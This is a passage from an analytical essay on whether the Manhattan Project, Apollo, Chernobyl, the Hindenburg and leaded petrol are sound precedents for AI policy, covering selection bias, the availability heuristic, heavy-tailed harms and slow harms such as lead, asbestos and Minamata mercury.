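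Creating the Synthetic Fuels Corporation may have been a sensible decision with a bad outcome. Congress set it up in 1980, after the Iranian Revolution sent oil prices up sharply. By 1986 oil was cheap again, which was good for the country but made synthetic fuel uneconomic, and the corporation closed. The Congressional Research Service also blames environmental problems, poor management and the Reagan administration's lack of support.

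Suppose a programme costs $10 billion. There is a 25% chance that oil stays expensive and the programme saves the country $60 billion. Otherwise it saves nothing. The expected saving is 0.25 × 60 = $15 billion, which is more than the cost, so the programme is worth starting. But three times in four, people will remember it as a $10 billion waste. These numbers are invented. The real plants may have been too expensive to make sense at any likely oil price, but the low price in 1986 doesn't show whether they were.

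The verdict on the Fifth Generation project also depends on when one judges it. Its engineers bet on machines with many processors working at once and on programming in formal logic. In 1992 both bets seemed to have lost to ordinary computers, which had improved faster than the Japanese planners expected. Modern AI runs on chips that perform huge numbers of calculations in parallel, but it owes little to formal logic and probably little to the project.

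### How seldom large projects meet their targets

Bent Flyvbjerg's database of more than 16,000 large projects from 136 countries gives some idea of what is normal. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner report that 47.9% of the projects met or beat their budgets. Only 8.5% met their targets for both cost and time, and 0.5% also delivered the benefits their planners had promised.

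Most of these projects are things like railways, dams, buildings and computer systems, so the figures may flatter the prospects of a programme that has to invent something. Results also vary enormously by type. The average cost overrun was 1% for solar power and 73% for information technology. An AI programme that mostly builds data centres might therefore do much better than one that depends on a discovery, and the choice of comparison does a lot of the work. (Flyvbjerg's own remedy for optimistic plans is to forecast from the results of similar past projects.)

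Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui argued in 2018 that Flyvbjerg's earlier findings on transport exaggerated overruns, partly because they measured costs against very early estimates. The size of the Manhattan Project's overrun also depends on which estimate is used. Wellerstein compares the final cost of about $2 billion with the $400 million that Vannevar Bush, one of the project's organisers, suggested to President Roosevelt in December 1942, a fivefold increase. The Congressional Research Service compares a final cost of $2.2 billion with an earlier estimate of $148 million, an increase of about fifteenfold.

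On either figure, the Manhattan Project would fail Flyvbjerg's cost test. It arguably missed its original purpose too. The scientists who first urged the government to act feared a German bomb, and Germany surrendered two months before the first American test. Apollo did better. It met Kennedy's deadline and, depending on which NASA total is used, cost either close to the roughly $20 billion that NASA's administrator suggested in 1961 or about a quarter more.

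A project can miss its targets and still be worth doing, but the Manhattan Project cost at least five times its estimate, and Congress might want to consider that when an official promises a new one.

### The case for the two models

The best argument for citing the Manhattan Project and Apollo is that they prove a government can move very fast. Roosevelt gave final approval for the bomb in December 1942, and the first one exploded 31 months later. Apollo took a little over eight years from Kennedy's speech to the landing. One example is enough to refute the claim that a large state programme can never work quickly, however many other programmes have failed.

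To move quickly, the Manhattan Project paid for uranium enrichment and plutonium production at the same time, because nobody knew in 1942 which method of making bomb fuel would work. A normal programme would have tested the methods first and built one plant. Paying for both wasted some money because both worked, but it would have saved years if one had failed. An AI programme in a hurry could also fund several technical approaches before anyone knows which is best. Chessen and Martell recommend something similar, because private investment is concentrated on one family of methods.

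Supporters can go further and say that the two programmes succeeded because of the traits the research service identified, and that the failures lacked them. The economists David Mowery and Richard Nelson and the innovation scholar Ben Martin made the most careful version of this argument in *Technology policy and global warming* (2010), which opposed a Manhattan Project for climate change. In their account, the bomb and the Moon landing suited a central agency because only the government would use the result. Climate technology has to suit millions of buyers around the world, who will adopt it only if it is affordable and works in local conditions. They thought American programmes in agriculture, medicine and information technology offered better lessons, because public money there had supported many different users and developers.

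This is a useful correction, but agriculture, medicine and information technology are also famous successes. The same problem applies to the Human Genome Project, which Wellerstein suggests as an alternative. These examples resemble AI more closely, but they are still chosen from among successes, so the selection bias remains.

### Which traits people noticed beforehand

Explanations of success are easy to find afterwards. There are 28 ways to choose two programmes from the eight discussed here, so a trait that exactly two of them share has a 1 in 28 chance of picking out the Manhattan Project and Apollo by luck. Someone who checks 20 unrelated traits of this kind has a 52% chance of finding at least one that does. A trait deserves more confidence if people named it before they knew the results, or if it also picks out the successes among later programmes.

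A foreign threat is a poor predictor of a programme's success. The Americans worked on a nuclear aircraft partly because they feared the Soviet Union would get one first, and in 1958 a leading aviation magazine wrongly reported that a Soviet one was already flying. Japan's Fifth Generation project alarmed the US government enough that it started its own programme, which spent about $1 billion and also fell short of its aims. Threats do help programmes get funded, but even an imagined threat can do that, and the programme may still fail. This seems relevant to a commission's proposal that the US race China to AGI.

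Money doesn't separate the two groups either, since energy research in its best-funded years cost as much per year as Apollo.

A single clear goal looks like a more promising explanation for success, but it is suspiciously easy to see one in hindsight. The Congressional Research Service lists five official goals for Apollo, including scientific exploration and American preeminence in space, yet describes the goal as "clear and singular". Government auditors blamed the failure of the nuclear aircraft partly on changing objectives, but the purpose of the atomic bomb also changed, from deterring Germany to attacking Japan. The two cases do differ, because the physicists were building a bomb throughout, while the Air Force kept changing what sort of aircraft it wanted. Kennedy also stated the Moon landing and its deadline in advance, so that part of the explanation isn't hindsight. Even so, a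 clear goal doesn't guarantee success, since the Synthetic Fuels Corporation missed one that specified both a number and a date.

The explanation that best fits other cases is that the government was the customer. In 1971, nine years before Congress set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, Nelson and George Eads argued from nuclear power stations and a planned supersonic airliner that the government was badly placed to develop products for commercial markets. The Human Brain Project, which began after both the 2009 and the 2010 comparisons, had many kinds of user and no single customer. It lost the support of much of its field within a year, and in July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its aims and management. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, is a later success that fits the explanation. The government ordered hundreds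 of millions of doses in advance, and regulators authorised the first vaccine in December 2020, seven months after the programme began.

Three cases are a small sample, and Warp Speed comes to mind because it worked. The nuclear aircraft shows that having a government customer isn't enough for a programme to succeed. A programme with only one customer can quickly lose its whole market if that customer's needs change. By 1961 the Air Force had long-range missiles and much less use for a bomber that could stay in the air for days.

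### Whether AI programmes fit

The Genesis Mission is much more like 1970s energy research than like Apollo. It began with a list of at least 20 challenges, has since taken on goals for quantum computing, and needs universities and companies to adopt what it produces. There will also be no particular day on which scientific productivity visibly doubles. The mission may still succeed, but Apollo's success is hardly any reason to expect that. The refrigerator research may be a better guide to what it will achieve, which would be a few cheap projects with very large returns and many others that are forgotten.

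An AGI project would fit the model somewhat better, because the Pentagon could be a customer. But the AI companies it hired would have many other customers, and experts could argue for years about whether a system had matched people in every cognitive domain. Chessen and Martell prefer Apollo to the Manhattan Project as a model for AGI because Apollo was public and civilian, and they think secrecy would destroy trust. They may be right about trust, but Apollo's admirers usually say it worked because it had a single objective. Chessen and Martell's version has seven, including teaching the public about AI, building power stations and conducting diplomacy with China.

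If American science does become twice as productive by 2035, people will probably remember the Genesis Mission as another Apollo. It will be hard to tell whether the mission deserves the credit, because companies are developing the AI models anyway and scientists would use them without a federal programme. Nobody had this doubt about Apollo, since no company was going to the Moon. The department could help by keeping records of the thousands of proposals it turned down. Some of those teams will go ahead with other money, and comparing their results with those of the projects that narrowly won funding would show more about what the mission achieved than any comparison with the Moon landing.

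## Chernobyl, the Banqiao dam and which disasters are remembered

Like Apollo, the disasters people cite are not typical. In November 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, predicted that AI would soon cause a "Chernobyl". The collapse of the Banqiao dam in China in 1975 probably killed several times as many people as Chernobyl, but few of his listeners would have recognised a reference to it.

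### A reactor and a dam

On April 26, 1986, operators at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine were running a safety test on a reactor at low power, with several protective systems switched off. The reactor had two serious design flaws. Its power tended to rise when the cooling water boiled, and its control rods could briefly raise it further as they entered the core. When the operators tried to shut the reactor down, the power surged and the reactor exploded. It burned for about ten days and spread radioactive material over much of Europe.

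Banqiao was a clay dam in Henan province, finished in 1952. Its designers planned for 30 cm of rain in a day, but in August 1975 a typhoon dropped 106 cm in a day, according to The Economic Observer's *The Forgotten Legacy of the Banqiao Dam Collapse*. The hydrologist Chen Xing had recommended 12 sluice gates, but the builders installed five, and silt partly blocked those. Officials also ordered the operators not to open the gates fully at first, because the land downstream was already flooding. The dam gave way shortly after 1 a.m. on August 8, and about 60 others failed in the same storm.

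Estimates of the death tolls vary enormously. Those below come from governments, United Nations agencies, scientists and campaigners, and include figures reported in The Economic Observer and Human Rights Watch's *The Three Gorges Dam in China* (1995).

| Disaster | Estimated deaths | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | About 30 | The explosion and acute radiation sickness in 1986 |
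| Chernobyl | 4,000 | Eventual deaths among the roughly 600,000 most exposed people (UN agencies) |
| Chernobyl | 16,000 | Eventual cancer deaths across Europe |
| Chernobyl | 93,000 or more | Eventual cancer deaths (Greenpeace) |
| Banqiao and nearby dams | 26,000 | The flood itself (official figure) |
| Banqiao and nearby dams | 86,000 | The Chinese government's internal figure |
| Banqiao and nearby dams | 171,000 | The flood, and the famine and disease that followed |
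| Banqiao and nearby dams | 230,000 | An estimate by eight Chinese critics of the Three Gorges dam |

Most of the deaths attributed to Chernobyl are calculated, because nobody can tell which cancers the radiation caused. Suppose 100 million people each receive one extra millisievert, about as much radiation as they get from nature in five months. A standard assumption is that each sievert adds 5 percentage points to a person's risk of fatal cancer, and that smaller doses add proportionately less. That gives 100 million × 0.001 × 0.05 = 5,000 deaths, though the true number is zero if such small doses are harmless. About 20 million of these people would die of cancer anyway, so no survey could detect an extra 5,000.

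The flood deaths could in principle be counted, but the government kept the records secret and both sides had a motive to distort the count. Officials wanted to defend their dams, and the eight critics wanted to stop a much bigger one. The official count of 26,000 looks too low even for drownings alone. Local figures suggest that about half of the 36,000 people in one commune that received no warning died. That would leave only about 8,000 of the official deaths for the rest of an area where the flood affected some 10 million people. In a neighbouring town that was evacuated, 827 of 6,000 people died. Banqiao was therefore probably the deadlier disaster, although anyone who accepts Greenpeace's number for Chernobyl and the official one for Banqiao would conclude the opposite.

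### How the news got out

The Soviet and Chinese governments both tried to keep their disasters quiet. The Soviet government failed because the radiation crossed the border. On April 28 it set off alarms at a nuclear station in Sweden, and that evening the government admitted the accident in a few sentences. In August, Soviet experts gave a detailed account to the IAEA in Vienna. International studies, survivors' memoirs and an HBO television series followed.

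The Banqiao flood in Henan set off no alarms abroad. The Chinese press did not report it, and foreign news services apparently never found the story, according to Tuxill. Bowdoin College's *Information Suppression and Disaster Surfacing* recounts that a report reached senior officials in 1979, but others disputed it and it stopped circulating. When Human Rights Watch published its account in 1995, few people outside the party leadership and a circle of dam specialists knew what had happened. Si's *The World's Most Catastrophic Dam Failures* (1998) gave a fuller history in English. China declassified the documents in 2005. While HBO's *Chernobyl* was airing, The World of Chinese's *Dam in Distress* noted that Banqiao had only a few documentaries from Chinese state television.

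There seems to be no good count of how often writers cite each disaster, but they cite Banqiao mostly when writing about dams and Chernobyl in arguments about almost any dangerous technology. Human Rights Watch and Tuxill brought Banqiao into the argument over Three Gorges, and The Economic Observer used it to question a later wave of dam building. Macleod's *Reflections on Banqiao* is an exception, since it presents the disaster to chemical engineers.

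### Ease of recall

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They called this the availability heuristic. In one experiment, people heard the names of 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. When asked whether the list had more men or more women, 80 of 99 people wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other participants were asked to recall the names, and they remembered about 12 of the famous ones and 8 of the rest.

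In their better-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether letters such as K and R appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Most people said the first, presumably because it is easier to think of words by their first letter, but all five letters in the experiment are more common in third place. These letters weren't typical, because 12 of the 20 consonants are more common in first place and Tversky and Kahneman deliberately picked from the other eight. When Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer tested a wider range of letters in 1998, availability predicted people's answers poorly. The experiment with names has held up better, since Stuart McKelvie found the effect again when he repeated it in the 1990s.

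Sarah Lichtenstein, Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues applied the idea to danger in 1978. They told people that about 50,000 Americans died in car accidents each year and asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. These are some of the results, rounded:

| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 180 |
| Tornado | 90 | 560 |
| Asthma | 1,900 | 510 |
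| Homicide | 18,900 | 5,600 |
| Diabetes | 39,000 | 1,500 |
| Stroke | 209,000 | 7,100 |

People overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. Drama may not be needed to explain this, because people who are unsure tend to give middling answers. Its effect shows in comparisons between causes. People thought homicide killed nearly four times as many Americans as diabetes, when it actually killed half as many. Newspapers may have contributed. In 1979, Barbara Combs and Slovic checked two newspapers and found about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, though disease killed nearly 100 times as many people.

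In 2005 Hertwig and colleagues compared several explanations for people's estimates of how common different causes of death are. Two did about equally well: that people think of deaths among those they know, and that they have a rough sense of the true frequencies but pull their estimates towards the middle. The basic pattern is therefore fairly secure, but vivid news stories may matter less than the 1978 study suggested. Still, hardly anybody outside the affected regions knew a victim of Chernobyl or Banqiao, so for disasters like these people have little except the media to go on.

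### Dread and repetition

Some dangers frighten people more than their death tolls would suggest. *Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) describes surveys in which members of the League of Women Voters and college students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while a group of experts ranked it 20th. Dread and unfamiliarity explained much of the variation in how risky people thought different hazards were. Dread covers a lack of control and the potential to kill many people at once, and unfamiliarity covers dangers that are new, invisible or slow to take effect. Radiation scores high on both. A dam can also kill many people at once, but flooding is a more familiar danger.

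Kimberly Fox-Glassman and Elke Weber repeated the original survey online in 2016 and found much the same two dimensions. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that using averages for whole groups makes the results look stronger than they are. In his analyses, these qualities explained only about a fifth of the differences between individuals.

Slovic sees some logic in the public's fears. A train crash may kill many people and reveal little about trains, while a small accident in a technology nobody fully understands can be a sign of worse to come. That is a good reason to pay more attention to Chernobyl than its early death toll alone would justify, and the same reasoning would apply to an AI accident that killed nobody.

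*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, a 1999 paper by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes how such fears can spread. When someone voices a worry, people who know little about the subject take it as evidence of danger, and others go along to avoid seeming callous. As more people talk about the danger, it comes to mind more easily, which convinces still more people. Campaigners, whom Kuran and Sunstein call "availability entrepreneurs", try to start this process or keep it going. One of their main examples is the alarm in the late 1970s over chemical waste buried at Love Canal in New York state.

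Experiments support one step of this account. A 2010 review by Alice Dechêne and colleagues found that people are more inclined to believe statements they have heard before. But Kuran and Sunstein's cases are all scares that spread widely, so they can't show how often campaigns fail. Opponents of the Three Gorges dam publicised the Banqiao disaster with a shocking death toll, but it still didn't become widely known, so their campaign may have partly failed.

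### Other reactors and other dams

Two cases suggest that secrecy can matter more than the type of danger in which disasters people remember. In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals and contaminated a large area. The Soviet government hid the accident for three decades, and few people today have heard of it. In 1889 a dam above Johnstown, Pennsylvania, burst and killed 2,209 people. Reporters arrived quickly, and the flood is still famous in the United States. If dread were the main explanation, people should remember the nuclear accident better than the flood, though two cases chosen to make a point don't prove much.

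Practical obstacles also affect what writers cite. The inquiries into Chernobyl produced reports in English with dates, diagrams and numbers, while most of the evidence on Banqiao was in Chinese and remained closed until 2005. A writer in a hurry will avoid a disaster whose death toll might be 26,000 or 230,000. Filmmakers need an event that happens on a particular day, which excludes slow harms such as lead poisoning from petrol.

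### Predictions of an AI Chernobyl

Hinton's prediction is the most specific of the recent ones. "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," he told The Guardian, according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*. He meant an attack on energy systems by AI agents, acting alone or under someone's direction, that would black out power grids or bring down the financial system for an extended period. He thought the world could recover and that its leaders would then take notice. Later that month, Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, also quoted him as seeing a "significant chance" that AI could exterminate mankind. This claim is separate and far larger, and a blackout in 2027 would be only weak evidence for it.

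The computer scientist Stuart Russell has passed on a remark by the head of an AI company, whom he doesn't name. In the version in Gardels's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, the executive doubts that governments will step in before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and considers such a disaster the best case because the alternative is that they do nothing until something much worse and perhaps irreversible happens. Russell told NDTV the same story at a summit in India in 2026. The remark is second-hand, but Russell has reported it consistently.

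Other executives seem to worry about the effect on their business. Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* cites reporting by The Economist that they fear a catastrophe would turn the public against AI. An "AI Chernobyl" can therefore mean a long blackout, a disaster big enough to bring regulation or a scandal that ruins an industry. Hinton's version includes a date and a mechanism, but unless people say in advance which meaning they intend, almost any bad year for AI could seem to confirm the prediction.

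The history partly supports the unnamed executive. Within five months of Chernobyl, governments had agreed on two treaties, one on warning other countries of nuclear accidents and one on helping after them. A treaty on the safety of power stations took until 1994. Banqiao killed more people but produced no international response, because other governments didn't know about it. A disaster has to be public as well as large to have the effect the executive hopes for. An AI accident that a company or government kept secret might change very little.

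### What the Hindenburg ended

Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, prefers a different precedent, the German airship Hindenburg, which caught fire while landing in New Jersey on May 6, 1937, killing 36 people. Wooldridge said in early 2026 that the disaster destroyed global interest in airships, which were "a dead technology from that point on", and that AI runs a real risk of a similar moment. Landymore's *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster* lists some of Wooldridge's scenarios, including a deadly software update for self-driving cars and a bad AI decision that brings down a major company. RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026) adds an AI-driven breach of airline systems, and reports that he expects something of this kind to happen because companies are rushing products to market.

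Wooldridge is right that the fire ended a service. Another German airship was on its way home from Brazil at the time, and after it landed no large rigid airship carried paying passengers again. But the industry was already small. Britain had given up on such airships after the R101 crashed in 1930 and killed 48 people. The US Navy had lost the Akron in 1933 and the Macon in 1935 and built no more rigid airships. By 1937 only one company, a German firm with two airships, was flying passengers across the Atlantic this way.

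The Germans also kept trying, and in 1938 they launched a sister ship to the Hindenburg that was meant to use helium, which doesn't burn. The United States controlled nearly all the world's helium and refused to sell them any after Germany annexed Austria. The ship flew with hydrogen and without paying passengers until shortly before the war, and the government scrapped it in 1940. In June 1939, Pan American had started carrying passengers across the Atlantic by flying boat, which was much faster than an airship. If the Hindenburg had landed safely, the airship service would probably have lasted about two more years. Smaller airships without a rigid frame did much better, and the US Navy flew more than 100 of them in the Second World War.

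The crash of the helium airship Akron killed 73 people, twice as many as the Hindenburg disaster, but people remember the Hindenburg. The Akron went down in a storm at night off the coast of New Jersey, with no cameras nearby. Newsreel crews filmed the Hindenburg, and a radio reporter, Herbert Morrison, recorded his horror as it burned.

Wooldridge has also picked a disaster after which the technology disappeared. Ocean liners survived the Titanic, and jet airliners survived the 1954 crashes of the first one, the Comet. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, Uber eventually sold its self-driving business, but other companies carried on. These examples come from memory too, so they don't give a base rate, but they are a reason to look at what else was happening to each technology. The airship had one remaining passenger operator, few customers and a faster rival about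 to arrive. AI has many suppliers and uses, so one terrible accident seems more likely to end a product or a company than the whole technology.

### When extreme cases deserve weight

It would be a mistake to conclude that people should ignore extreme cases and look only at typical ones. Some kinds of harm are heavy-tailed, which means that a few very large events make up most of the total. Here are 100 invented accidents:

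| Number of accidents | Deaths in each | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 90 |
| 9 | 100 | 900 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The typical accident kills one person, but the average is 10,990 / 100, or about 110, and a single accident causes 91% of the deaths. A researcher who draws ten of the 100 accidents at random will miss that one nine times in ten, and will then find an average of about 10. The typical case, or even a small random sample, is therefore a poor basis for deciding how much to spend on prevention.

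Peter Burgherr and Stefan Hirschberg of the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland compiled severe accidents in energy production from 1969 to 2000. They found 11 in hydropower, which killed about 29,900 people. The failures of Banqiao and the neighbouring Shimantan dam accounted for 26,000 of these deaths. Without that one event, the average death toll per accident falls from about 2,700 to about 390. If that event killed 171,000 people instead of 26,000, the average rises to nearly 16,000.

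The heavy-tail argument is a good defence of citing disasters, but it supports citing the most harmful ones, which aren't always the famous ones. It also requires knowing how often such disasters happen, which we can't infer from Chernobyl's fame. In the invented example, someone who vividly remembers the worst accident and assumes that one in ten is like it would estimate an average of about 1,000 deaths, nine times too high.

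The worst event so far may also be a poor guide to the worst that can happen. Lu Youmei, who ran the company that built the Three Gorges dam, told The Economic Observer that engineers design every dam around the most severe flood in history. At Banqiao, the rain in one day was three and a half times what the designers had planned for. The record of AI incidents is much shorter than the record of floods on Chinese rivers, and AI systems keep changing, so the incidents of 2026 are very little evidence of an upper limit on the harm a later one could do.

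## Leaded petrol and harms too slow to become precedents

People who argue about dangerous technologies rarely cite leaded petrol, which did most of its damage over half a century, to tens of millions of children. The Chernobyl and Banqiao disasters, by contrast, each began on a known day. The history of leaded petrol also includes a sudden disaster, in October 1924, which led to bans within weeks.

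### The refinery deaths of 1924

In December 1921 researchers at General Motors found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of petrol stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites too early. Treating a gallon cost a penny. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and in 1922 the US Public Health Service asked whether the additive might endanger the public. Thomas Midgley, who led the research, replied that the company had considered the question very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". The petrol went on sale in February 1923 (Kovarik, *ETHYL*, 2005).

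Making the additive was far more dangerous than using it. Between September 1923 and the autumn of 1924, the additive killed seven workers at factories in Ohio and southern New Jersey, but nobody outside the companies connected the deaths, and they drew no public attention. Then five men died within about a week at a Standard Oil refinery near Elizabeth, New Jersey. Some had hallucinated and become so violent that they were put in straitjackets. The story made front pages around the world, and New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol. These deaths probably drew more attention because they came so close together and because the refinery was just across the river from New York's reporters.

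The Public Health Service held a conference on leaded petrol in Washington on May 20, 1925, which lasted less than seven hours. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive, argued that 27 months of public use should have been enough to reveal any poisonings. A lack of known poisonings in that time would have been good evidence against a poison that drove motorists mad within days, but hardly any against one that took years to act. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that spring that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed.

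Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of medical experts investigated. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, describes the committee's seven-month study of 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. In January 1926 the committee found "no good grounds" for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged the government to continue the research. Sales resumed, the government did not continue the research, and by the mid-1930s at least 70% of American petrol contained lead.

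### Kehoe, Patterson and Needleman

For the next 40 years the industry paid for nearly all research on the additive, and Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, ran most of it. Kehoe insisted that critics had to prove harm. His studies were unlikely to find any, because he had no unexposed group for comparison. He first compared workers who handled the additive with others at the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that some lead in the body was natural. When critics objected that the whole plant was contaminated, he tested farmers in a remote village outside Mexico City. They also had lead in their bodies, which he took as confirmation.

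Clair Patterson, a geochemist, was trying to measure the age of the Earth when he found lead contaminating everything in his laboratory. In 1965 he argued that Kehoe had confused typical levels of lead with natural ones. Patterson and colleagues used ice cores, deep-sea fish and ancient remains to estimate that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. Kehoe, who reviewed the 1965 paper for the journal, recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson soon lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

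Patterson had shown that the lead was unnatural, but not what it did to people. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues reported on baby teeth collected from more than 2,000 schoolchildren. Those with more lead in their teeth did worse in class and scored about 5 points lower on IQ tests. According to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* (2005), this was the first convincing evidence of lower IQ at fairly low exposures. The 1926 committee couldn't have known about it. But the government also failed to fund the follow-up studies its own experts had requested, and that failure is much easier to criticise without hindsight.

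By 1979 lead was already being phased out of petrol, largely because it ruined catalytic converters. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required car makers to cut other pollutants by 90%, and they chose to do it with converters containing platinum, which lead damages. From 1975 most new American cars needed unleaded petrol. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also ordered refiners to reduce lead on health grounds, partly because it feared that somebody would invent a converter without platinum, according to the Oxford Lead Symposium. Ethyl and DuPont, a chemical company that made the additive, sued and won in 1974, but they lost on appeal in 1976, when the court held that the agency didn't have to wait for proof of actual harm.

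The average gallon of American petrol contained 2.2 grams of lead in 1973, and from 1986 the limit was 0.1 grams. Young children's average blood lead fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, almost 97 years after the refinery deaths.

### An estimate of the lost IQ points

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that 170 million Americans alive in 2015, or 53.5% of the population, had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood as young children. In 2015, 5 micrograms was the official level of concern. They put the total loss from lead at 824 million IQ points, an average of 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, 5.9 points on average.

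McFarland and colleagues based their calculation on blood tests of 11,616 young children from national surveys between 1976 and 2016. No such surveys exist for earlier years, so they estimated levels back to 1940 using the relationship between blood lead and leaded petrol use from 1976 to 1993. They then converted blood lead into lost IQ points with figures based on *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (Lanphear and colleagues, 2005), which pooled studies from several countries and found no threshold below which lead was harmless.

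The figure of 170 million has a margin of error of 2.8 million at 80% confidence. That margin is too narrow, because it assumes that the relationship between leaded petrol and blood lead was the same before 1976. Lead from old exhaust stays in the soil, so a given amount of petrol may have been associated with higher blood lead in 1980 than in 1950. The people with the largest estimated losses were all born before the surveys began. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (2025) reports that 11% of children tested in screening programmes between 1972 and 1975 had more than 40 micrograms, whereas McFarland and colleagues estimate that only about 7% of children born around then had more than 30. The programmes probably looked for children at high risk, so this is only a rough check, but it gives no sign that the estimate is too high.

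The IQ total is less certain. McFarland and colleagues report it as 824,097,690 with no margin of error, which implies far more precision than the method allows. The total depends on how much of the link between lead and IQ is causal, since children with more lead in their blood also tend to be poorer. The pooled studies adjusted for such differences, though perhaps not completely. If the true effect were half as large, the loss would still be about 412 million points. The total also includes lead from paint and pipes, but *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* (2026) attributes all of it to leaded petrol, which was the main source for most of the period.

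### Why nobody saw it

A loss of 5 IQ points can't be detected in one child, because nobody knows what the child would have scored without the lead. Even a doctor who compared 20 children with high exposure and 20 with none would learn little. Scores have a standard deviation of 15, so chance alone would typically produce a gap of 4 or 5 points between groups that small. Reliably detecting a true difference of 5 points takes about 140 children in each group, and by the 1960s it would have been hard to find 140 American children without much lead in their blood.

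The effect is large across a whole population. Holtcamp (2012) explains in *Brain Tax* that researchers often call an effect clinically insignificant when it is small for each child, although it can add up to a heavy burden. If the average IQ of a million children falls from 100 to 95 and the spread stays the same, the number scoring below 70 rises from about 23,000 to 48,000. The number above 130 falls from about 23,000 to 10,000, but no parent could tell whether their own child had crossed either threshold because of the shift.

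Henderson had also told the 1925 conference that 999 out of 1,000 ordinary doctors would probably fail to recognise the poisoning in someone who had inhaled the lead. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* (Mielke, 2018) reports that scientists couldn't measure small enough quantities of lead to study the problem properly until the 1940s.

Companies with money at stake made the evidence harder to assemble. In 1943 the physician Randolph Byers reported behaviour problems in 20 children with a history of lead poisoning. Lead industry officials offered him research money and threatened to sue when he refused it. In 1982 a scientist working with the industry accused Needleman of manipulating data, and in 1991 a law firm that represented Ethyl prompted a further inquiry. Investigations cleared him both times. Disputes like these can delay action on any hazard, but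 especially when the evidence is statistical, because a study might always have missed another variable.

People then forgot the dispute of the 1920s. Kovarik reports that none of the lawyers in the 1974 case knew about it. When Chicago banned leaded petrol in 1984, The New York Times called the ordinance the first of its kind, though the paper had covered the earlier bans. Kovarik's longer essay, also called *ETHYL*, lists how historians have classified the episode. Several treated the additive as a heroic invention. One called the affair the "Three Mile Island" of the 1920s, after the American reactor accident of 1979, a comparison that focuses on the refinery deaths and leaves out most of the harm.

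### Asbestos and Minamata

Needleman and Gee's chapter is in *Late lessons from early warnings*, two volumes of case histories that the European Environment Agency published in 2001 and 2013. Two of the other cases help show which features of a slow harm keep it out of public memory.

| Harm | Early warning | Main response | Years between | Can one patient reveal the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
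| Leaded petrol, United States | 1922 | Rules to cut lead, 1973 | 51 | No |
| Asbestos, Britain | 1898 | Ban on nearly all uses, 1999 | 101 | Often |
| Mercury at Minamata, Japan | 1956 | Factory stops the process, 1968 | 12 | Yes, once doctors knew the disease |

A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, warned about asbestos dust in 1898. A 1930 government study found scarred lungs in about a quarter of 363 asbestos workers, and new rules on factory dust followed in 1931. The rules did little for builders and others who handled asbestos outside factories. In 1960 doctors in South Africa described 33 patients with mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, and nearly all of them had probably breathed asbestos. The cancer usually appears decades after exposure, but it seldom has any other cause. Patients can therefore trace their illness to asbestos and often sue those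 responsible, whereas a person whose IQ was slightly lowered by leaded petrol can do neither.

At Minamata, the chemical company Chisso released mercury into a bay where families fished. The first official report of patients came in 1956. Hajime Hosokawa, a doctor at the company's hospital, fed factory waste to cats and they fell ill, but the company told him to suppress the result. As with lead, the poisoning took years and the company denied responsibility. But the victims had unmistakable symptoms and lived in one place, and photographers could show what had happened to them. Minamata became world famous, and an international treaty on mercury is named after it.

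Slowness alone therefore doesn't keep a harm from becoming a precedent. Asbestos was one of the main comparisons in early debate about nanotechnology. What seems to matter more is whether anyone can point to a victim and say what hurt them. Three cases can only suggest this, and these three come from a collection with a strong selection effect of its own. The agency's editors mostly chose hazards where people had missed or ignored warnings, so the average delay in their volumes can't show how long governments usually take. (The second volume did include a review of alleged false alarms.)

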